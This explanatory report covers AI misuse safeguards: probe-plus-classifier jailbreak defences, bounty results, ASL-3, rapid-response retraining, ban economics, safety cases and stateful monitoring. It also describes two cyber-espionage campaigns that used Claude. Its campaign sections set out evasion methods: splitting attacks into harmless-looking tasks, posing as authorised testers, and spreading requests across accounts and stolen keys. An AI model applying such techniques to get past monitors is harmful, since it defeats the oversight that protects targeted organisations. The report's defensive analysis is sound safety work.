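Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are weights learned in training, b is a constant, and a higher z means harm is more likely. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a large open model from Google, the team calculates that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

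The team smoothed the probe's score over neighbouring tokens because a single odd word could otherwise raise an alarm. Some answers begin innocently and become harmful later, but each training label covers the whole exchange, so a simple training method would teach the probe to flag the innocent opening too. The team avoided this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe rated most likely to be harmful.

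When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For instance, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so the second stage can cancel a false alarm. The combination also helps against attacks, because the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. However, the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests.

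The team compared four designs, starting with its rebuilt version of the first generation. It counted a flaw as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
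| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In a post about the new system, Anthropic reports that it needs about 1% extra compute, down from 23.7%, and that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The team's own comparison also shows a clear saving in compute, but how far refusals fell depends on the baseline. The 0.38% came from the small 2025 sample. When the team measured a first-generation system on real traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%, and against that baseline the fall is about a third. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

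Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to discover, but no universal jailbreak. Four of the flaws in the rebuilt first generation let testers get answers to all the target questions, after an average of 27 hours' work each. The exchange classifier had one such flaw, which took 100 hours to find.

Testers found too few flaws to rank the designs with confidence. At the first generation's rate, they would have been expected to find about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts. If flaws turn up at random, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final design may well be the strongest, but its result in this test could also be due to luck.

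### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. As an illustration with invented figures, take a service that receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it correctly flags 950 requests and misses 50. It also flags 99,999 harmless ones, so the share of flags that are right is

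950 ÷ (950 + 99,999) ≈ 0.94%.

Catching every harmful request would add only 50 correct flags. Halving the false positive rate would help more, but still leave about 98% of flags wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

Whether this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only blocks the answer, one harmless request in a thousand goes unanswered, and the user can rephrase it. If it banned every flagged account, almost everyone it banned would be innocent. Human review would be slow and expensive. At two minutes per flag, it would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days. Passing flagged exchanges to a second classifier is much cheaper. In December 2025 Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which would be 5.5 million exchanges a day in this example.

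Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but they do not prove it. False positives tend to recur on the same accounts, since a chemist whose work triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again. A company therefore needs further evidence, which it can gather with slower offline classifiers, before it bans anyone.

### What unsuccessful testing says about well-funded attackers

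The failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours sets only a loose lower bound on the work needed to find one. If testers of the same skill found one every 580 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. A team of ten working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half. The result makes it unlikely that such testers could find a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, but it doesn't show that a small professional team would need months.

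Hours added up across many separate testers also differ from the same number of hours worked by one team. The prototype's 183 active testers averaged about 26 hours each, and they probably spent much of that time learning the system and repeating one another's failures. An organised group could share what it learned, write its own software and build on partial successes.

In some respects the testers had an advantage over criminals. Anthropic described the prototype's design to them and told them which answers had passed. In the later tests it also gave them sample questions with the grading criteria. But a bounty attracts only people who would accept the reward. Anthropic raised the maximum to $35,000 for its later tests, and its February 2026 risk report gives a figure of $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. A government or a criminal group might value one far more highly and would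 have good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic watches illicit markets partly to learn whether jailbreaks sell for more than it pays.

The second-generation paper reports that bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in the design that preceded the final version, which ran two classifiers in sequence. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The number of hours one group spends without success is therefore weak evidence of how a design would hold up against a group with better tools.

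Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they found that a well-resourced attacker could get past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on at least 92% of harmful test prompts while the model lost less than 5% of its performance. The earlier 2026 paper, published four months before, had given Anthropic some reason to hope that jailbreaks would make answers less useful. In that paper, two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, a science test, from 74% to 49% and 32%, although the team warned that attackers could probably find methods that did less damage.

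The classifiers still hinder people who lack those resources. Anthropic's risk report notes that widely known universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can find with an internet search, can overcome the refusal training of most current models. For its own classifiers, the company said it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, though testers had privately reported some jailbreaks that took longer to fix than it had hoped. Someone with little skill who wants help with a known weapon must therefore discover a jailbreak, buy one or persuade somebody to share it, each of which takes time or risks exposure.

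Anthropic argues in its risk report that its safeguards stop individuals and fairly small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help expert-backed groups develop new ones, Anthropic says a developer should show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic did not claim to meet that standard in February 2026, because it judged that its models could not yet give such groups significant help.

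## The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025: monitoring, bans and quick repair

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first commercial model it protected with Constitutional Classifiers. The company expected some attackers to get past them, so it also set up ways to find successful jailbreaks and repair the classifiers, often within days. Whether that is fast enough depends mainly on how long an attacker needs the model's help.

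### What the ASL-3 standard required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that sets the safeguards the company must use according to a model's dangerous capabilities. In 2025 it grouped those safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. The baseline, ASL-2, included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

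Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model was capable enough to need the standard, but the model clearly outperformed its predecessor in tests related to these weapons, and the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

The part of ASL-3 that concerns misuse required safeguards that made the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the seven criteria. The company had to:

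- map the ways in which someone could misuse the model catastrophically;
- build a series of defensive layers;
- show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently;
- find and repair jailbreaks quickly enough that they did not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe;
- decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable, and review it regularly;
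- set rules for giving trusted users a less restricted model;
- document how its models would meet these criteria on other companies' platforms.

The criteria on repair, monitoring and trusted users all mention keeping logs.

The standard contains no numerical target. Anthropic explains in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it had no solid real-world statistics to calculate the risk, so it took the standard to require identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that someone could read the standard more strictly, as requiring it to block unlikely paths too or to stop every attempt. Anthropic's choice of reading matters because it both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. Under the reading it chose, a successful jailbreak after release does not in itself mean that the safeguards have failed.

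### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere. It concluded that the most worrying projects would take weeks or months and involve difficult steps that often go wrong. A non-expert would need to ask the model dozens of questions along the way.

Getting that much help requires a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic worried most about "highly effective" ones, which leave the answers accurate and detailed. When it released the model, Anthropic said the ASL-3 measures were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks, or to keep people from learning single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

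Anthropic was less sure that attackers would need help for so long. A novice might quickly get a complete plan from the model and then spend months carrying it out alone. Anthropic thought this less likely, because someone with months to spend would benefit more from advice as problems arise. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, although it expected the safeguards to reduce the risk from them too. If the assumption is wrong, a jailbreak that works for only an afternoon could give an attacker enough help before Anthropic repairs it.

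### The layers around the model

Before release, Anthropic ran two tests of the real-time classifiers, using only existing attacks. The first applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 prompts. The classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. The second used a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty. The classifiers blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

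A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on any of its human feedback platforms, where contractors use its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed this in a later risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Those figures measure exposure, not misuse. Red-teaming the public product would not have revealed the gap.

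Anthropic supplements its real-time classifiers with stronger offline ones, which can use more computing power on each exchange and show how often the real-time classifiers miss something. It also planned to run the offline classifiers on the accounts of bug bounty testers. Anthropic knows these testers are trying to break the safeguards, so it can check whether its monitoring detects them.

The bug bounty initially paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, with more for broader jailbreaks that drew out better answers. In the public challenge of February 2025, the four people or teams who got answers to all eight questions took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took fewer than 33. At 50 hours, the top payment works out at $520 an hour. Anthropic hoped the payments would persuade people to report jailbreaks they might otherwise have sold or published.

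Anthropic hired threat intelligence firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that nobody reports. The firms also look for stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model. Keys from some organisations are especially valuable to attackers because Anthropic exempts certain vetted customers from the classifiers so they can do legitimate work in biology. It still monitors these customers and can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

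Anthropic's baseline standard already called for detecting violations of its usage policy and enforcing the policy, and the company did not present account bans as a separate ASL-3 layer. The ASL-3 criterion on repair lists reporting to law enforcement as an example of a suitable response. Anthropic did not publish how many suspicious requests lead to a ban or how it stops a banned user from returning.

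It said that adjusting the classifiers to stop a new jailbreak could often take 1 to 10 days, depending on how dangerous and widely known the jailbreak was and how much the change would disrupt other users. An attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might require a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months.

### Rapid response: repairing a whole family of jailbreaks

Anthropic adopted a method that tries to block a known jailbreak and others similar to it, because an attacker can get around a block on the exact wording by changing a few words. After someone spots a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, aimed at different harmful requests. Engineers retrain the classifier on these variations and on harmless prompts, check how many harmless requests it now blocks, and deploy the new version.

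The idea dates from November 2024, when Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to searching for a perfect defence. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of release. They tested the approach with six published jailbreak strategies and three language models, each with a classifier that screened requests. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy and had a language model attempt 1,000 variations per strategy.

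Retraining the classifier on these variations cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also altered each strategy to imitate an attacker who adapts, and the success rate of these unseen versions fell by a factor of more than 15. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was about 12% when the classifier was trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of variations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

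Anthropic later tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier attacks reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. This is a harder test than one with artificial variants, because people wrote the later attacks in real attempts. But they wrote them against the old classifier, so the test does not cover attackers who adapt to the repaired one.

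The repair also raised the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably offset this increase. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, but putting it into service could add days. Most of the delay in a real case would therefore come from noticing the jailbreak and releasing the repair.

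Peng and colleagues write that rapid response depends on the developer discovering the jailbreak before criminals have made much use of it, and on each failure doing little damage. They caution that it may be inadequate by itself if a single answer could directly cause serious harm.

### Keeping a detector up to date

Rapid response needs someone to spot the first example of a new jailbreak. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks by itself. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations, all dated from February to December 2023.

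Most of the jailbreak prompts were partly simulated. About 900 came from online forums and similar sources. The team built the other 3,000 from archived pages of a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. It sampled ten jailbreaks for each day. Half were drawn in proportion to their popularity, to represent novices, and half in proportion to how fast their votes were rising, to represent people who follow the latest techniques. The team then inserted a harmful request into each. The data therefore give a reasonable picture of how jailbreaking trends changed, but they do not record what attackers typed each day.

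Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They compared it with a detector that they retrained every week. At the end of each week, the current version labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests, and the next version was trained on those labels as though they were correct. With both detectors set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, the fixed one missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining with labels from people worked no better.

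A detector can improve by learning from its own judgements because jailbreaks changed gradually. If it recognises this week's slightly altered version of an old jailbreak, it can learn the new features, which help it to recognise next week's version. The process fails if the detector starts out too weak or the change is too abrupt. With only one week of human labels at the start, the detector could not reach the same low rate of false positives. At a looser setting of three false positives per 1,000, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a detector retrained with human labels.

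The self-trained detector's main weakness was attacks of a kind absent from the data. For two such automated attacks, it caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that succeeded in producing harmful answers. Piet and colleagues had built a second system for such cases, which judges a suspected jailbreak by its effects. When a model gives a harmful answer, this system separates the jailbreak from the accompanying request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether it works on those too. It caught 79% and 51% of the same prompts. On the ordinary data it missed more than the self-trained detector did, so it would be more useful for alerting human analysts than for blocking requests.

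The low miss rate of 0.3% applies to a fairly easy version of the problem. The 3,000 simulated samples drew on only 76 different jailbreaks, many of which recurred from week to week. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it, and they left out attacks that unfold over several messages. Their results support frequent retraining against jailbreaks that spread publicly, but are much weaker evidence that it would work against a skilled attacker who keeps a new technique private.

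### How often a working jailbreak would be available

Anthropic judged from its evidence on discovery and repair that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for Opus 4 would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Under this forecast, if each jailbreak worked for five days before a repair, a new one could appear every 25 to 50 days. The company later said it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, which suggests that the forecast was, if anything, too pessimistic about public jailbreaks.

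If jailbreaks are available on only one day in five to ten, somebody who needs advice on each of 60 days can get it on 6 to 12 of them. But a patient attacker could save up questions and ask them all when a jailbreak appears. Intermittent access therefore obstructs a project most when each question depends on the result of the previous step.

Anthropic also expected jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse, and it tested this with 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. Each had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards wrote significantly better plans than the other two groups. The group using the jailbroken model did no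 better than the group using only the internet, even though technical problems had led to it getting an extra day.

Eight people per group is a small sample, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak would have the same effect. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that well-resourced attackers could jailbreak Anthropic's models without making them much less capable, which supports the warning.

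The forecast covers only public jailbreaks. Someone could also find or buy a private one, exploit a customer's exemption, or steal the model's weights. Anthropic considered each of these unlikely. For example, a private jailbreak would give lasting help only if the attacker found it well before bounty hunters and others did, and kept it secret. That reasoning is weakest for unusually skilled attackers. Fifty hours of work, the average in the public challenge, is also a small addition to a project that already takes months.

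In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. In the same announcement, it replaced much of the policy behind them, partly because it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. It kept the safeguards, and its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the remaining risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

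### What bans can and cannot do

Even a safeguard that almost always works can fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 64% after 50 attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about 98% after 200. Some automated attacks rely on this and send many variations of a request until one gets through.

Bans make repetition expensive. If each try succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average to get one answer. All but the last of these fail, which makes (1 − p)/p failures. If each failure leads to a ban with probability d, the average number of bans per answer is

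d × (1 − p)/p.

The table applies this to two attackers who each want eight answers and face a 10% chance of a ban after each failure. One has no reliable technique and succeeds on 2% of tries, while the other has a universal jailbreak that succeeds on 95%. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| | No reliable technique (p = 0.02) | Universal jailbreak (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tries per answer | 49 | 0.05 |
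| Bans per answer | 4.9 | 0.005 |
| Bans for eight answers | about 39 | about 0.04 |
| Chance of getting all eight without a ban | about 1 in 1.5 million | about 96% |

The last row comes from the chance of getting one answer before the first ban, p/(p + (1 − p)d), raised to the eighth power.

In the model, every try is independent and has the same chance of success. Each failure carries the same risk of a ban, a successful try carries none, and a banned attacker always comes back. Real attackers learn from refusals, so their chance of success should rise, while the company may become more suspicious after each failure. Some questions are also harder to get answered than others. More realistic assumptions would change the numbers, but a technique that rarely fails would still give the company few failures to punish.

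Bans for failed attempts can therefore deter people who rely on narrow jailbreaks and have to struggle for each answer. They can also slow the search for a universal jailbreak, which usually involves many failures. But they hardly affect someone who copies one that already works. To stop that person, the company has to detect harmful answers that its real-time classifiers missed, then fix the weakness.

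Here a longer project helps the defender. If offline monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each successful harmful exchange, independently of the others, it has a 57% chance of catching at least one of eight and a nearly 99% chance of catching at least one of 40. On average, the first detection comes at the tenth exchange. An attacker who asked one question a day would then still have most of the 40 questions left when the company began its repair, but one who asked them all in an evening would already have the answers.

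The value of a ban also depends on how hard it is to get a new account. If a new account takes ten minutes to get and the company cannot link it to the old one, 39 bans delay the attacker by six and a half hours in total. That delay grows to 78 days if identity checks mean that each new account takes two days. Linking accounts requires information about users or their past requests, which is one reason monitoring leads to disputes over stored data.

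Stricter bans also affect legitimate users. If each block carried a 10% chance of a ban, a biologist whom the classifiers wrongly blocked 20 times a year could expect two bans. A company can reduce this problem by warning users first and suspending accounts temporarily, but those steps give an attacker more tries.

### Putting a price on safeguards

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of reasoning into a method for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to do harm from those based on its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the second kind,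 for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice with less than $30,000 to cause large-scale harm.

The basic measure is the time an attacker needs. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain over time. Because constant bans would interrupt the testers, the developer instead tells them when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty. A separate team determines the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

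The developer then estimates how the extra time affects an attacker's chance of success. If a novice with an unguarded model makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, the novice reaches the same point later:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where p is the chance of having succeeded after the number of days in brackets. Safeguards reduce the danger in this model because some people give up before they get that far. The added risk from releasing the guarded model is

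U = a × D × ∫ [p_guarded(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt.

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p_none is the chance of success without the AI model, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying.

In a hypothetical case, there are 100 attempts a year, and half the people give up after 30 days and the other half after 90. The safeguards triple the time everything takes, so a novice has the same chance of success after 90 days with the guarded model as after 30 days with the unguarded one.

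| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Unguarded model | 2% | 6% | 4.00 |
| Guarded model | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25 |

Releasing the model adds 3.45 expected successes without safeguards and 0.70 with them. The developer would multiply 0.70 by the damage from each success and compare the result with a limit it had set in advance.

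The limit must also hold after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks. In the safety case, the developer keeps paying testers, lets them search the internet and black markets as a criminal would, and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month. If it cannot repair the safeguards in that time, it restricts access to the model.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared and made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices who had just gained full access still needed time to finish their projects. Anthropic's usual repair time of 1 to 10 days would fall well within that period, but the weeks or months it needs to fix a fundamental weakness might not.

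The three-month figure depends on settings that Clymer and colleagues chose as an example, and they describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also assumes that a new jailbreak does not encourage more people to try. A well-publicised one might, and the risk would rise in proportion to the number of attempts. A developer can choose cautious values throughout, but values that are too cautious will produce false alarms about safe products.

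The method works best for the kind of threat Anthropic assumed, a long project that needs many answers. Clymer and colleagues say it is difficult to apply where a few requests could cause significant harm or where there are many ways to cause it. They leave threats that unfold too fast for repairs as an open problem. Cyberattacks can have all three features.

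## Attacks spread over many requests: two campaigns that used Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. A year later it described another group that had used Claude against about 50 organisations. In both campaigns, the attackers gave Claude the work as many small technical tasks. A safeguard that checks each request separately is unlikely to detect such an attack. Anthropic also has less time to notice it than it would have with a weapons project lasting months.

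### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the first campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

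The attackers built software around Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets the model write and run code. After a person chose a target, the software split the attack into tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The attackers also posed as employees of security firms doing authorised tests. Because their software kept track of the whole attack, each copy of Claude could do its part without being given the attack's purpose.

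Where the attackers got in, Claude collected passwords, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a target to attacking it. In one example from Anthropic, finding and exploiting a weakness took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

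### Two weeks to detection

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress about the campaign in December 2025. According to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Anthropic detected the attackers within two weeks of their first confirmed offensive activity. An automated system raised the alarm, and staff began to investigate immediately. Graham listed cyber classifiers and pattern-matching rules among the company's detection systems, but did not say which one had detected the attack. Anthropic's report says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection.

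Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed open for more than three weeks after the attacks began. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed three to ten hours in total to exploit a weakness and copy a database, so the attackers had plenty of time to finish a theft before anyone noticed.

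At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham replied that the group had hidden its location behind a private network, divided the attack into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model. In his written testimony, he added that the group spread these parts over many accounts. LaCasse's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that Graham also said Anthropic would have flagged the activity earlier if its systems had recognised that the users were in China.

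Magaziner suggested that any request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag, because the person asking might be an attacker. That rule would also flag every company that uses Claude to check its own systems. The rule would be more practical if a flag led to closer monitoring instead of a refusal.

Anthropic responded to the campaign by improving its cyber classifiers. It also began work on early detection of autonomous attacks and on better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts.

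### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers objected that outsiders could not check the 2025 report. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of a campaign such as the attackers' internet addresses or the signatures of their files. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these traces, other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. The Stack quoted a researcher known as djnn, who complained that little of the information was verifiable.

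Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public.

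Critics also questioned how much of the attack the AI had carried out. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Klein told CyberScoop that people had done the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude, and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that without Claude the operation would have taken a team of about ten.

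Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated beyond what standard tools could do, and how often people had stepped in. The day after publishing its online summary, Anthropic corrected a claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had actually made thousands of requests, often several per second.

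Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would suppress open-source models. A report about a powerful and dangerous product can serve the company that sells it. But the most important finding for safeguards is that attackers misused Claude for up to two weeks before Anthropic noticed, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent that. The finding also holds whether Claude did 90% of the work or much less.

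### The operation against about 50 organisations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the second case, a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking people who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. CyberScoop said Chinese undergraduates ran part of the operation, though Anthropic identified only two of the operators as students. Anthropic says some of the material they collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not say that a government directed them.

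The group targeted roughly 50 organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance and manufacturing, as well as several government agencies. Anthropic describes three successes:

- The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company.
- It gained access to a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them.
- It retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

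Anthropic also writes that the operators directed their hands-on work only at victims in China. That is hard to reconcile with the theft from the Southeast Asian agency, unless the group's automated systems retrieved those records.

A lead AI agent divided the work among many other agents, which ran at the same time. An agent here is a model that can use software tools and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so an agent could resume an attack where an earlier session had stopped. Some of the work continued while the operators were away.

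The group also used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products, and found several in a major product that organisations use to detect intrusions. The group developed working attacks on other network and security equipment, then tried to break into government equipment of the same types.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to detect related activity. It did not say how it had found the group or how long the group had been active. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's usual sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information, and any of these could have exposed the group. One automated search for flaws produced more than a dozen possible findings in a single month, so the operation probably lasted at least a month. The published facts don't show whether the improvements Anthropic made after the 2025 campaign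 helped it catch this group sooner.

The September report does include indicators of compromise for several other groups, which partly answers the earlier criticism, but not for this one.

### Why the sequence matters

A classifier can recognise some harmful requests without any context, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this direct harm and says it shaped the design of models that screen single prompts. Splitting a harmful project into many requests produces messages that are harmful only in context. Anthropic says each task in the 2025 campaign appeared legitimate in isolation. It does not describe the Changsha group's individual requests, but defenders also scan networks and take security software apart to look for flaws, so requests for such work can look legitimate.

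A stricter classifier would not solve this problem, because the evidence of intent is spread across the sequence. Weak evidence can become strong as it accumulates. If each request is L times as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate tester, and the requests count as independent evidence, then after n requests

odds of an attacker = starting odds × Lⁿ.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker and L is 2. A monitor that scores each request alone never estimates the chance of an attack at more than about 2 in 10,000. If it includes the user's earlier requests, its estimate rises to about 9% after ten requests and 62% after 14. If the attacker spreads those 14 requests evenly over seven accounts, the estimate for each account reaches only about 4 in 10,000 until the monitor links them.

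Real requests are not independent, because a professional who scans a network will normally go on to test the weaknesses found. A long series of such requests may therefore be legitimate. Other features of the sequence can reveal more, such as similar attacks on 30 unrelated organisations or the use of passwords stolen from one victim to enter another system, but a single request may show none of them.

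A provider could keep the running record as full conversations, a short summary updated after each exchange, or only a suspicion score. Summaries and scores contain less confidential material, but they may omit details that only later prove important. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites espionage campaigns as one reason for keeping prompts and answers for 30 days.

The notes that the Changsha group saved for its agents could also have helped a monitor. A session that opens with a list of targets and stolen passwords contains more evidence of intent than an isolated request to scan a network. But agents given small tasks by a lead agent may need only a fraction of those notes.

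Stolen API keys make it harder to connect an attacker's requests to one another. The September report describes criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another attacker used stolen keys for a month and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. An account's history may then contain both a legitimate customer's requests and some of a criminal's, while the rest of the criminal's requests are in other accounts.

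### How much a running record helps

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) compares a monitor that combines signals from many conversations with a standard monitor that does not. In the first, several moderately suspicious signals can together trigger a review. The experiment used simulated traffic in which harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations by 10 or 100 to one.

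| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With shared record | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With shared record | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With shared record | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The shared record caught more campaigns with the same number of false alarms, or the same number of campaigns with about half the false alarms. It also caught them sooner. The study's measure of detection time was 25.4 harmful steps at the setting in the last row, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor at a setting that caught only 68.3% of campaigns.

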